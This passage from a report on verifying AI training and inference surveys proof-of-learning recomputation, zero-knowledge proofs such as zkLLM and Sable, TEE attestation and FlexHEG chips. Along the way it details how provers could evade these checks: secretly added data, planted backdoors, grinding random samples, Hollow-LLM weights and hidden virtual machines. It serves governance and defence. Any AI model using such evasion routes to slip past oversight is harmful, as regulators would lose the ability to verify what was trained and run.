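Choi and colleagues tried this on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens, and on published checkpoints of Pythia models with up to a billion parameters. In one simulated forgery, they joined the first half of one run to the second half of another. The memorisation test detected this because the final model showed no trace of the data from before the join. In another forgery, they presented points on a straight line between two sets of weights as checkpoints, and these also failed the test. The test could also detect that a prover had left out as little as 5%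 of the data it claimed to have used in a segment.

Secretly added data is harder to detect, because the verifier can't test for text it has never seen. When Choi and colleagues added 5% undeclared computer code to a single segment, the memorisation test didn't detect it. But the weights moved unusually far in that segment, and repeating it exposed the mismatch. They concede that a prover who adds a modest amount of data to a few segments would escape detection. This makes the method unsuitable for finding copyright violations or *backdoors*, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. A prover might also be able to hide an unusually large change in the weights by temporarily using a lower learning rate than it reported.

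#### Removing the tolerance

As with inference, accepting approximate results leaves room for small secret changes. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way for different types of chip to arrive at exactly the same weights. The trainer and the auditor both calculate with more digits than the model needs and round after each layer, which usually removes the differences between chips. But if one chip gets 1.4999 and another gets 1.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 1 and 2. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded in such borderline cases, and the auditor rounds the same way.

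On three types of NVIDIA chip, this method gave identical weights for ResNet-50, an image model with 23 million parameters trained from scratch, and for a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters trained further on Shakespeare. Training took the trainer 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. For GPT-2, the auditor needed only about 21 of the 92 million rounding records from each step.

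The scheme is "optimistic" because everyone accepts the trainer's result unless an auditor challenges it. The auditor then repeats the entire run. Each side hashes its checkpoints, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until it has one hash for the whole history. If the two final hashes differ, the sides work back down through the pairs to the first checkpoint on which they disagree. With 10,000 checkpoints this takes about 14 comparisons, and a judge has to repeat only one segment to find out who is wrong.

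This arrangement suits a customer who has paid for a small training job, but not a regulator. Choi and colleagues note that a government that repeated every run in full would need as much compute as all the developers combined. But a verifier who repeats only a sample can also use exact rounding and then treat any mismatch as a failure.

Storage is a bigger obstacle. The compressed rounding records for GPT-2 took up 18 megabytes per 512-token step. At that rate, the 8.8-billion-token run by Choi and colleagues would produce about 300 terabytes of records for a half-gigabyte model. A prover could probably avoid storing the records by recreating them only for the chosen segments, because repeated runs on the same type of chip gave identical results.

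Other researchers make the arithmetic the same on every machine, so that nobody has to record rounding. *RepDL*, an open-source library from Microsoft, fixes the order of additions and the rounding for both training and inference. *Verde* (2025) uses a similar library and has several companies do the same job for one customer. If their results differ, a referee finds out who is wrong, and the customer gets the right result as long as at least one company is honest.

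### Why training is harder to check than inference

The most obvious difference from checking a finished model is the amount of computation. The 300 checks in the example repeat 3% of the run. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, that is 3 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly 800,000 times as much as a day's check of 3,200 typical requests to a finished model. This would keep about 1,200 H100 chips busy for a month at full speed. Real training software runs below full speed, so the checks would need more chips or more time, and the trusted cluster would have to be a small data centre.

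Shorter segments reduce the computation needed for checking, because the chance of detection does not depend on segment length. With 100,000 segments, 300 checks repeat only 0.3% of the run. The prover then has to keep ten times as many checkpoints, and Shavit warns that each one may take up terabytes. At one terabyte each, 100,000 checkpoints fill 100 petabytes. To avoid storing so many, Choi and colleagues suggest that the prover keep widely spaced checkpoints. When the verifier chose a segment, the prover would repeat it on the prover's own chips and save closely spaced checkpoints along the way. The verifier would then choose among the new, shorter segments, and could continue until a segment was short enough to check.

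The equipment is also harder to reproduce. A large run divides each step among thousands of chips and adds up their results, so the order of addition depends on the network as well as on each chip. Srivastava and colleagues leave runs across many machines to future work. If the prover uses proprietary chips, the verifier may be unable to obtain any. The software that selects and shuffles the data can also cause problems, but Jia and colleagues largely avoid them by logging which items went into each step, so the verifier doesn't have to rerun that software.

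Cankaya has demonstrated exact repetition of inference on the kind of models that companies deploy. The largest language model that either Choi's or Srivastava's team trained had 124 million parameters, less than a hundredth the size of many models in ordinary use. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of partial repetition as medium and expect it to take one to five years. According to Baker and colleagues, detecting code and data that a prover has designed to pass partial repetition is another unsolved task.

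Reinforcement learning poses a separate problem because the training data do not exist until the run creates them. The model produces answers, a program or a person scores them, and the next update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The prover therefore can't commit to the data in advance or derive a seed from them. Both Shavit and Choi and colleagues leave this case unsolved. A verifier might be able to combine the two kinds of repetition by regenerating the answers from the nearest checkpoint and then repeating the update. The verifier would still have to rely on the log for anything that came from outside the model, such as a web page the model read or a person's score.

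### What a pass establishes

A prover that passes has given good evidence that the declared data and code, run from the declared starting point, produced the declared model. The verifier can then check the training compute, the data and the finished weights against the rules.

A genuine training record for one model does not rule out that the prover secretly trained another. Shavit acknowledges this about companies that might volunteer their transcripts, and the full plan adds chip inspections for this reason. Other proposals use compute accounting, which checks that the declared jobs add up to all the computation the chips could have done.

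A pass also doesn't mean that the data are harmless. If someone planted a backdoor in the declared data, repeating the run reproduces the backdoor. A prover could also train a forbidden model in secret, have it write millions of documents, and declare them as the training data for a second model. Every segment of the second run would pass, so the verifier would have to ask where the data came from.

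If a verifier cares only about what the finished model can do, it does not need to check the training run. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the developer commits to the finished weights before the auditor picks test sequences, then proves cryptographically how well the model performs on those sequences. The work required does not grow with the length of the training run, but the proof does not show how much compute or which data the developer used.

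## Proving a computation without revealing it

All the checks described so far require someone other than the prover, or a machine that both sides trust, to load the prover's weights and repeat its work. The weights may be a developer's most valuable asset, and a rival state would want them. A *zero-knowledge proof* removes the need to load the weights elsewhere and repeat the work. The prover does extra computation on its own computers and sends the verifier a file. The verifier can check this file to confirm that the original computation was correct, without seeing the weights.

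### The statement

For a language model, the prover proves a statement like this:

*I know weights w that match the published commitment C, and the model with weights w gives the answer y to the request x.*

Both sides know C, x and y, but only the prover knows w. Without the commitment, the statement would be almost worthless, because the prover could choose any weights that produced y.

A proof system needs three properties. An honest prover can always convince the verifier (completeness), a dishonest one has only a negligible chance of doing so (soundness), and the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true (zero knowledge). Cryptographers test the third property by checking whether someone without the weights could fake a record of the exchange that no feasible program could tell from a real one. If so, the real record contains no usable information about the weights.

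*zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) is designed for a regulator who sends a company test questions and wants to be sure that the company's real model produced the answers. The request is therefore public. A prover could also hide a customer's request by committing to it and proving a statement about the commitment.

The architecture usually stays public, including the number of layers and the sizes of the tables of weights, because the verifier needs it to know which calculation the proof is about. Sun and colleagues assume that developers describe it in their technical reports. Many leading developers no longer do, so even a perfect zero-knowledge proof would require them to reveal details they keep secret.

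### Checking a large sum with a few random questions

When a model multiplies two tables of numbers, each entry in the result is a long sum. Most of the systems in this section check such sums with the *sumcheck protocol*, which dates from 1992. A very small example shows how it works. Let

f(a, b) = 2a + 3b + ab,

where a and b can each be 0 or 1. The four values are 0, 3, 2 and 6, so the correct total is 11. Suppose the prover claims 12.

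1. The verifier asks for the sum over b only, as a formula in a. The true formula is 5a + 3, which gives 3 + 8 = 11. To defend its claim, the prover has to send a false one, such as 6a + 3, which gives 3 + 9 = 12.
2. The verifier picks a random value for a, say 7. The false formula gives 45, so the prover now has to defend the claim that f(7, 0) + f(7, 1) = 45. The true value is 38.
3. The prover sends a formula for f(7, b). The true one is 14 + 10b, but this adds up to 38, so the prover sends 14 + 17b, which adds up to 45.
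4. The verifier picks a random value for b, say 4. The false formula gives 82. The verifier looks up the single value f(7, 4), finds that it is 54, and rejects the proof.

Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a cheating prover goes undetected only if the verifier happens to pick the crossing point. Sun and colleagues draw the random values from about 2^254 possibilities, so the chance of this is negligible. The number of rounds grows very slowly with the number of terms, and a sum with 16 million terms needs only 24 rounds.

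For the final lookup, the prover uses a commitment that lets it reveal the committed formula's value at one point and prove that the value is right, while keeping the rest hidden. The formulas the prover sends along the way would still leak a little information about the secret numbers, so zero-knowledge versions of the protocol mask them with random values.

### The steps for a language model

1. The prover turns the model's numbers into integers, because the protocol needs exact arithmetic. Sun and colleagues multiply each number by 65,536 and round, so a weight of 0.1234567 becomes 8,091.
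2. It commits to the weights. This took 986 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, but the prover has to do it only once per model.
3. It runs the model on the request and records the intermediate results.
4. It produces the proof, working backwards from the answer. Each layer's output depends on the previous layer's output and on some weights, so a claim about one layer becomes a claim about the layer before it. The chain ends at the request, which the verifier knows, and at the committed weights.
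5. The verifier checks the proof, which took about four seconds for the same model.

Some operations are not sums or products. The *softmax* function, for example, which a model uses to decide how much attention to pay to each earlier token, requires exponentials. For these, both sides agree on a table of inputs and outputs, and the prover shows that every pair it used appears in the table. If s₁, s₂, … are the secret entries and t₁, t₂, … are the table's entries, it proves that

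Σ 1/(X + s_i) = Σ m_j/(X + t_j),

where m_j is the number of times it used entry t_j. The verifier tests the equation at one random value of X.

A single table of all possible inputs to the exponential would need about 2^80 entries. Sun and colleagues avoid this with the rule exp(a + b) = exp(a) × exp(b). They split each input into five parts, like the digits of a number, and need only five tables of 65,536 entries each.

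### What a proof costs

zkLLM was the first such system designed for large language models, and it is now mainly of historical interest. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a much faster one. Solberg also gives an account of FlashProve, which Anthropic developed at about the same time.

| System | Model | Tokens per proof | Time on one chip | Proof size | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
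| zkLLM | Llama-2, 13 billion parameters | 2,048 | 803 seconds (A100) | 188 kB | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 | 92.5 seconds (RTX PRO 6000) | 135 MiB | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion, about 16 billion active per token | 1,024 | about 9 seconds, in batches of 24 (H100) | 18.8 MB | Yes |

The time zkLLM takes depends heavily on the set-up. Based on a rerun, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that it would take about 25.5 minutes for a 32-layer model. This is 1.9 times the published figure for the 13-billion-parameter model, although the rerun used a different version of the card. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 388 seconds for the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with the 620 seconds reported by Sun and colleagues.

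Sable is 40 to 64 times as fast as zkLLM per parameter and token, partly because it ran on a newer chip. A proof still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model on the same tokens, so the reasons to choose it over recomputation are secrecy and a result that anyone can check later. At public rental prices, a proof for a request of 4,096 tokens costs only 6.4 cents.

However, Sable doesn't yet keep the computation fully secret, because its proofs reveal some of the computation's values. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, and therefore recommends Sable only for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but its commitment can be used for at most 688,127 batches. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design that removes this limit by using fresh random values to mask every weight-dependent part of each proof.

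A Sable proof covers every token of the reply, the random sampling of each token, and the rule for when to stop. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the model's most likely continuation of a passage. It doesn't check random sampling, and a reply still passes if the operator cuts it short.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* shows how much faster proving can be with weaker guarantees. The prover commits to all intermediate values in about 6 milliseconds, then opens a few along a path through the network. But the prover has to reveal the weights on that path, and the method assumes that different models produce distinguishable values there.

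### Proving a sample of the answers

A zkLLM proof takes 803 seconds on one A100 chip, so proving every answer a service gives is impractical, but a verifier can demand proofs for a random sample. In a day, 100 chips could make about 10,760 proofs. If a share p of the day's answers were false, the chance of every proof passing would be (1 − p)^10,760, which is less than 5% if p is above 0.028%. If they all pass, the verifier can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 0.028% of the answers, or about one in 3,600, were false.

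This calculation assumes a 13-billion-parameter model and requests of about 2,000 tokens. As before, the verifier must pick requests at random after the prover has committed to all of them. If each proof took 1.9 times as long, the bound would rise to 0.053%. At Sable's speed, 100 chips could make about 93,000 proofs a day for a larger model and longer requests, which would lower the bound to 0.0032%. Even so, a service that answers a billion requests a day could give about 32,000 false answers a day without exceeding that bound.

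#### Proving parts of each answer

Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, reduce the work by proving only part of each computation. They split a run of Llama-2-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, into 163 chunks and commit to the values that pass from each chunk to the next. After committing, they pick three chunks at random and prove those, plus the two that connect the computation to the request and the answer.

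Registering the model took about 5.4 hours, and each proved inference took 13.9 hours. The verifier checked the proof in 46 seconds. Nearly all of the 13.9 hours went into running the model with slow integer software on ordinary processors. Committing to the values and proving the five chunks took 21 minutes. The model could process only eight tokens, so the prototype was a demonstration and not a usable service. Like Sable, it does not hide the weights.

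The sample is also very small. If one of the 161 chunks open to random selection is false, the verifier has a 3/161 chance of picking it, or 1.9%. Reaching a 95% chance of detection would take 160 separate audits of the same kind of cheating. Proving more chunks improves the odds but takes longer. For a model with 1.1 billion parameters, Lim and Yong needed 277 seconds to prove 7 of 47 chunks and 1,256 seconds to prove all 47.

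The prover must not be able to influence which chunks are sampled. Many proof systems save a round of messages by deriving the sample from a hash of the prover's own commitments. A dishonest prover can then alter a false value slightly, see which chunks are selected, and try again until the sample misses the false ones. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. The verifier can prevent this by supplying a fresh random number after the prover has committed.

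#### Auditing an ordinary service

In *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026), the auditor poses as a customer. It sends ordinary-looking requests, receives the answers, and then reveals itself and demands proof. By then, the operator has committed to the scores from which it chose each token. The operator must prove how far those scores are from those of a high-precision reference model. As in the token test described earlier, frequent large differences point to a cheaper model or lower precision.

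This lets the operator keep its normal floating-point software, which lost at most 1% of its speed in the tests. Auditing a single request detected a substituted model at least 42% of the time, but detected a model run at lower precision as little as 1.3% of the time. Guo and colleagues calculate that if the operator cheats on a tenth of its requests and an audit has a 1% chance of detecting a false answer, about 3,000 audits give a 95% chance of catching the operator.

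The analysis assumes an operator who cheats to save money and so has to cheat often. That assumption would not fit a state that wanted to hide a few important requests. The tests ran the reference model inside a trusted execution environment rather than using zero-knowledge proofs. Such an environment is a protected area of a processor that its owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Running the model this way was 400 to 900 times slower than normal inference, and the guarantee depends on trusting the processor's maker.

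### Proofs of training

Proving a training run is much harder. For every step, the prover has to prove the gradient calculation (the backward pass) and the update as well as the model's forward pass, and then link all the steps together. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, adds that training runs are long and often involve randomness.

Early systems worked only on tiny models. Kaizen, which *zkLLMPoT* uses for comparison, needed 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image model with 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take 102 days. The University of Waterloo's *Zero-knowledge Deep Learning* reports about one minute per step for a network of similar size.

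*VeriLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends proofs of training to language models with up to 13 billion parameters by proving *LoRA*, a kind of training that needs less computation. LoRA adapts a finished model to a new task by freezing its weights and training small extra tables that modify their effect. The proof covers the forward pass, the backward pass and the update, and hides both the weights and the data. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, proving takes about a thousand times as long as the training itself.

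If the same factor applied to a frontier training run, proving the whole run would take a thousand times as much compute as the training itself. Proving only a sample of 300 segments, as in the earlier example, would cover 3% of the run and still take 30 times the training compute. If the segments were a tenth as long, it would take three times the training compute. For now, a verifier of large training runs has to choose between recomputation in a place both sides trust and a proof about the finished model.

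*zkLLMPoT* takes the second approach and estimates that it would take 131 seconds to prove how well a 13-billion-parameter model performs on 512 tokens of the auditor's text. The estimate is the sum of separate timings of the main operations, run on artificial data, so a complete proof would probably take longer.

Where proofs of training are practical, they can establish facts that a proof about the finished model can't. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that the developer used only permitted data, stayed within agreed quotas, and did not skip or reorder any updates. The verifier learns that the developer followed the policy but doesn't see the data. With ZkAudit, a system described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a developer first proves that certain weights came from a committed dataset, and auditors can later ask for proofs of other facts about the weights or the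 data.

### What a valid proof leaves open

The proof applies to the integer model, which may not be the one customers use. Sun and colleagues found that the conversion barely affected how well their models predicted text. Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, which uses coarser numbers, had the same most likely token as the original 86.3% of the time. Lim and Yong measured about 85% agreement for their 1.1-billion-parameter model. These differences do not necessarily make a model worse. Solberg's integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within two percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics.

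An operator could serve the integer model itself, as Solberg intends, which avoids any mismatch. If it serves the original model and proves only an integer replay, the verifier has to accept mismatches in about one token in seven (13.7%). By the formula used earlier for recomputation, that rate leaves room for up to 0.58 bits of hidden information per token, nearly six times as much as the 1.3% rate for ordinary rounding.

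*Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof system in which the prover and the verifier may both round their numbers. The verifier accepts answers very close to the exact result and almost always rejects answers beyond a set distance from it. This is difficult because a cheating prover can shrink its error a little in each round of the protocol until it looks like rounding. The result is theoretical, and the paper gives no speed for a real language model.

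Even an exact proof doesn't show how much computing the prover did. Lim and Yong describe an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which a prover commits to secret weights that allow a large model to be run with very little computation. The answers are correct for those weights and the proofs pass, but the chips are nearly idle. A prover could declare such a model as its main workload and use the spare capacity for something else. To prevent this, the verifier would have to check that the committed weights belong to a real model, for instance by demanding proofs of its scores on difficult tests.

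Like recomputation, proofs don't detect undeclared work, such as a forbidden training run on other chips in the same building. To find that work, the verifier needs evidence from the chips or from their cables and power lines.

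## Using the security features that chips already have

Many data-centre chips can already sign statements about the software they are running. Their makers added this feature for cloud customers. A hospital that sends patient records to a cloud company wants to be sure that the company can't read them, and a developer who runs a model on someone else's machines wants the same assurance about the model's weights. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* points out that the cloud company doesn't trust its customers either, since their programs might attack its systems.

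The industry's solution is *confidential computing*. A program runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), the protected area of a processor mentioned earlier, and the hardware produces a signed report, called an *attestation*, identifying the program. A verifier could use attestations to check a prover's claims without waiting for a new chip design.

### From power-on to a signed report

A computer starts in stages. A small program in read-only memory loads the firmware, which operates the hardware. The firmware leads to the operating system, and the operating system runs everything else. Anyone who controls an early stage can tamper with all the later ones, so the checks begin at the bottom:

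1. At the factory, the manufacturer fuses a secret signing key into the chip, where no software can read it, and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the machine powers on, each stage checks the signature on the next stage before running it. This is *secure boot*, and it blocks system software that the approving party, usually the manufacturer, has not signed.
3. The hardware also hashes each stage as it loads and adds the hash to a protected register. This is called *measurement*.
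4. An outsider asks for a report and sends a random number. The chip signs a report that contains the measurements, the firmware version and the random number, which shows that the report is new.
5. The outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurements with the expected values.
6. If everything matches, the outsider sends its secrets, such as the key that decrypts a model's weights.

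In step 3, the register changes from R to

R′ = H(R ‖ H(x)),

where x is the software that is about to load and H is a hash function. Software can add to the register but can't reset it while the machine is running. A rogue program therefore can't erase the evidence that it loaded, because the hardware hashed it before it ran.

An AI server needs these checks on two kinds of chip. The AI chips do most of the arithmetic, but an ordinary processor runs the operating system and sends them work. Processors from Intel and AMD can create a *confidential virtual machine*, a simulated computer whose memory the processor encrypts so that the software managing the server cannot read it. The AI chip has its own memory, signing key and report. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, by Gloria Z (2026), a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes how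 designers connect the two. A start-up program in the virtual machine fetches the AI chip's report, the two chips encrypt the link between them, and the outsider receives both reports together.

Confidential computing adds far less computing overhead than a cryptographic proof because, as the security company Irregular explains, the model runs on unencrypted data inside the protected area. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports that protection reduced throughput by 1.0% to 7.5% for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) also found a negligible delay for large enough models in a Stanford test on a single H100. Solberg's proofs, by comparison, took at least 41 times as long as running the model. *OpenPcc* (2026) cites a method that computes directly on encrypted data and produces only about 0.2 tokens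 per second.

These tests measured inference. NVIDIA's protection covers up to eight linked chips, but a large training run links thousands, so the overhead of protecting a training run could be quite different.

### Testing a secret model on secret questions

Suppose an evaluator wants to find out whether a model helps people make biological weapons. The developer doesn't want to hand over the weights. The evaluator doesn't want to hand over the questions, because the developer could train the model to pass them. A TEE could let them run the test anyway:

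1. Both sides read the code of a test program that loads a model, asks it questions, marks the answers and outputs a score. Each calculates the program's hash.
2. A server starts the program in a TEE and produces an attestation.
3. The developer checks the attestation against the hash and sends the encrypted weights with their key. The evaluator does the same with the questions.
4. The program decrypts both inside the TEE and runs the test.
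5. It outputs the score, with a signature that ties the score to this program, this model and these questions.

The evaluator might write questions designed to extract the weights, but the score can carry very little information. A score out of 100 has 101 possible values, so it carries less than 7 bits, while a model with 100 billion 16-bit weights contains 1.6 trillion bits. Baker and colleagues suggest that the program could output just "pass" or "fail", and could allow the questions to run the model but not to access individual weights. The two sides would also have to limit the number of tests, since each one reveals a little more.

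The signed result should also include a hash of the tested weights. The verifier can compare it with the developer's commitment for the deployed model to check that the developer didn't submit a less dangerous model for testing.

The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential testing with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that builds privacy software. The pilot is good evidence that the procedure works between cooperating parties, but it provides little evidence about whether the TEE would withstand a developer determined to break into it. Baker and colleagues expect that current TEEs can be hacked.

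### Certificates for training and other work

Attestation can also connect a model to the data and code that produced it. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes a demonstration by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, and the start-up Mithril Security. The demonstration used a *trusted platform module*, a small security chip that most servers already have on their main circuit board. The module measured the server's software as it started. It then recorded hashes of the training code, the data and the finished weights, and signed a certificate that bound them together.

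Checking such a certificate doesn't require repeating the training, so the arithmetic doesn't have to be repeatable. This is an advantage over recomputation, but the demonstration was small. It covered only fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), used public data on Microsoft's cloud, and had no outside security audit. Aguirre and Millet write that a verifier could confirm the absence of backdoors, but they also concede that the system does not detect poisoned data. It is safer to rely on the concession, because neither certificates nor repeated training runs show that the data were harmless.

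Baker and colleagues propose *workload certificates* for every large job on a prover's chips, including both training and inference. Secure boot would make the chips run system software that the verifier trusts, and this software would produce the certificates:

1. The prover loads a job and declares whether it is training or inference, and where in memory the weights and data are.
2. The system software checks the declaration against the code and the movement of data. In training, for example, the chips regularly combine their results to update a shared set of weights.
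3. It runs any required tests on the model, or saves a log for later testing.
4. It signs a certificate of what the job used and produced.

The second step is the hardest. The software can't assume that whatever enters the cluster is training data and whatever leaves it is the model, because a prover could disguise forbidden weights as ordinary output or have one model generate training data for another inside the cluster. Baker and colleagues list detecting such disguises as an unsolved research problem.

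A prover could also delete an incriminating certificate. A counter in secure storage that goes up with each new job could reveal this. If the counter has reached 412 and the prover hands over 411 certificates, one is missing. The certificates could also record how much computing each job used, which would allow compute accounting. As a stricter measure, the chips could slow down unless the verifier confirms that it has received their latest certificates.

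Another loophole is that a chip without the trusted software could do unrecorded work in a cluster with chips that have it. To prevent this, each chip would have to check the others' attestations before working with them.

If all this worked, it would cover both declared and undeclared jobs on the chips in a known data centre. It would also give the verifier a more direct view than cables or power meters can, because the system software has access to the code and data. It would not find a hidden data centre, unless the chips there also could not run without the verifier's permission.

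Companies are starting to standardise simpler records of this kind. In August 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE (2026) announced TRACE, a common format developed with AMD, Intel and others. A TRACE record lists the software that ran, the policies that applied and the tools an AI agent used. A shared format would make records easier to compare, though each record is only as reliable as the hardware that signed it.

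### Services that outsiders can already check

The largest public trial of attestation is in consumer products. When a request needs a larger model than an iPhone can run, the phone sends it to a service described in Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (2024). Apple records the measurements of all the service's software in a public log that it can add to but can't secretly edit. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers whose attested measurements appear in the log can read it. Apple also publishes the software so that researchers can look for ways it might leak data.

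Apple allows itself up to 90 days after an entry appears in the log to publish the software, so a phone may trust a new version before any outside researcher has examined it. The log makes it hard to hide a bad version permanently, but it doesn't prevent Apple from using one for a while. Apple also supplies the program that does the checking on the phone, although Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* makes that program's source code available.

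In 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, which use Intel processors and NVIDIA chips. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that the extension was still a preview and that Apple's own servers would continue to run alongside it. The extension shows that the method isn't limited to companies that design their own chips.

Other companies have built similar services, and outsiders can check some of them more easily than others:

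- WhatsApp. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes a system in which the user's device checks the server's attestation when it opens a session.
- Google. Google had an outside auditor review the first release of its Private AI Compute and promised more attestation later. NCC Group (2025), which carried out a review, spent 100 person-days on it. *OpenPcc* still considers the system's assurances difficult to verify, so for now outsiders depend heavily on the auditor's word.
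- OpenAI. On 25 November 2026, the company began testing Private Inference with a few business customers. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, it will let customers verify the hardware's security independently. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, notes that OpenAI has not yet disclosed how the system works.

All these services protect users from the operator, but Gloria Z argues that a regulator could use the same mechanism to check on the operator. A rule might require every request to pass through a safety filter, and every server to log how much computing it does. An auditor would read the software once, then request an attestation from each server that it was running that software. The auditor could confirm that the filter was in place without reading anyone's conversations. Companies would have a commercial reason to maintain most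 of this technology, because customers want the privacy it offers.

This seems the best argument for starting with existing hardware, though Gloria Z adds that a company gains little by making a commercial product secure against a hostile state.

### What an attestation can miss

An attestation identifies a program by its hash. It doesn't show whether the program is safe, obeys the rules or has bugs. To find out, the auditor has to read the source code and needs evidence that this code produced the program with that hash. Ideally, anyone could compile the code and get an identical file. Gloria Z warns that this will be difficult for AI services, whose software is complex and often secret.

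The measurements may also be incomplete. A program can behave very differently depending on its settings, so a report that covers the program but not the settings proves little. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes several flaws that compromised the system's privacy before launch. Meta fixed them all, but the auditors concluded that any unmeasured input can become a vulnerability. Even complete start-up measurements may be out of date if someone finds a way to alter the running software.

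For limits on training, the most serious gap is that an ordinary attestation covers one virtual machine, not the whole chip. The operator could start a second virtual machine on the same server and never mention it. Gloria Z gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 chips, each doing 10^15 FLOP per second. If the operator diverts 1% of this capacity, the secret job runs at

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.01 = 10^17 FLOP per second.

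It would take about 116 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, the strict threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty. The attestations from the declared virtual machines would all be genuine.

Gloria Z suggests surprise tests to make this harder. The verifier could have a chip run a quick calculation with the declared model's weights. If the operator had moved those weights out of the chip's fast memory to make room for another job, the answer would arrive late. Such tests would probably catch an operator who swaps whole models in and out, but Gloria Z still lists tightly limiting undeclared computing as a problem with no settled solution.

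Everyone who relies on an attestation has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Whoever holds the keys that certify chips can create a valid-looking report for any software, without having a chip. Apple reduces this risk in Google's data centres by requiring components that could leak user data to have attestations rooted in at least two independent vendors, according to its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, so a forger would have to compromise more than one. It is harder to say whether rival states could accept any manufacturer.

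Even honest manufacturers ship products with security flaws. Google Cloud's *Release notes* announced a vulnerability in Intel's TEE firmware in February 2026 and one affecting AMD's system in April. Google Cloud announced another in Intel's firmware in August. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 across the two companies' confidential computing and related security features. A firmware update can fix many such flaws. Because the attestation includes the firmware version, a verifier can reject machines that haven't installed the update, but this protects only against flaws that someone has reported.

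Researchers with physical access have defeated current TEEs, and Apple says it does not rely on confidential computing alone to stop attacks from outside the protected area. Gloria Z notes that designers originally had software attacks in mind. Locked cages and cameras may be enough to stop a dishonest employee, but under a treaty, the party suspected of cheating may own the building and employ the guards. Existing features are therefore much better suited to a company's promises to its customers, or to a regulator who can inspect the site, than to an agreement between hostile states.

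Fixing the hardware itself would be slow and expensive. The same chip both does the work and reports on it, so improving its security may reduce its speed or delay its release. Baker and colleagues also point out that nobody can patch a flaw in the silicon after manufacture. By one estimate they cite, NVIDIA shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023, and replacing that many at $30,000 each would cost about $120 billion.

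## Building new chips that check and enforce rules

Chip companies design AI chips mainly for speed, so some researchers want to add separate hardware built mainly for checking. Their most ambitious plan is the *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or FlexHEG, which grew out of an idea by David Dalrymple, one of Petrie's co-authors. An early description, *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024), promised "genuinely multilateral control over frontier AI technology". Scher and Thiergart use the name more loosely, for almost any mechanism that monitors or restricts a chip from within.

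### The case for new hardware

In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification*, an essay for the American think tank IFP, Ammann and Dalrymple describe a dilemma for governments, which can either "forgo oversight and risk misuse" or inspect AI companies so closely that the companies lose their privacy. They compare AI to the used-car market before the odometer, when buyers held back because they couldn't tell how worn a car was. The market thrived once sellers could prove the mileage. Ammann and Dalrymple want chips that similarly let developers prove facts about their models without handing the models to an auditor.

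A processor that monitors all data entering and leaving an AI chip could in principle check almost any property of the computation, such as how much compute a training run took, which data it used, or whether a model passed a safety test. Its rules would be software, so the parties could add new checks without replacing the chips. It could also keep the details private and release only a signed yes or no. Petrie and colleagues see this as a substitute for an inspector trusted by all major powers, because they doubt that one can be found.

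The hardware could also have guardrails that "preempt violations", as the IFP essay proposes. For example, a chip might stop training a model that scores above a limit on an automated test of dangerous skills. Petrie and colleagues think prevention matters most against terrorists, who may not fear punishment, and states strong enough to resist it. O'Gara and colleagues add that governments might allow more chip exports if they could see how buyers used the chips.

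The device would still monitor only the computation. A model that searches a program for security flaws performs much the same computation whether its user wants to fix the flaws or exploit them, and Petrie and colleagues accept that the hardware can't distinguish the two uses.

### How FlexHEG works

A FlexHEG device has a second chip, the *guarantee processor*, beside the AI chip in a sealed enclosure. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes making this processor small, simple and open-source, so that outside experts can check it more easily than an AI chip. It would read the AI chip's instructions, memory and network traffic, and repeat a random sample of its calculations. The paper suggests making it about as powerful as one of the 192 computing blocks in NVIDIA's Blackwell chip, so that it could repeat roughly 0.5% of the AI chip's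 work.

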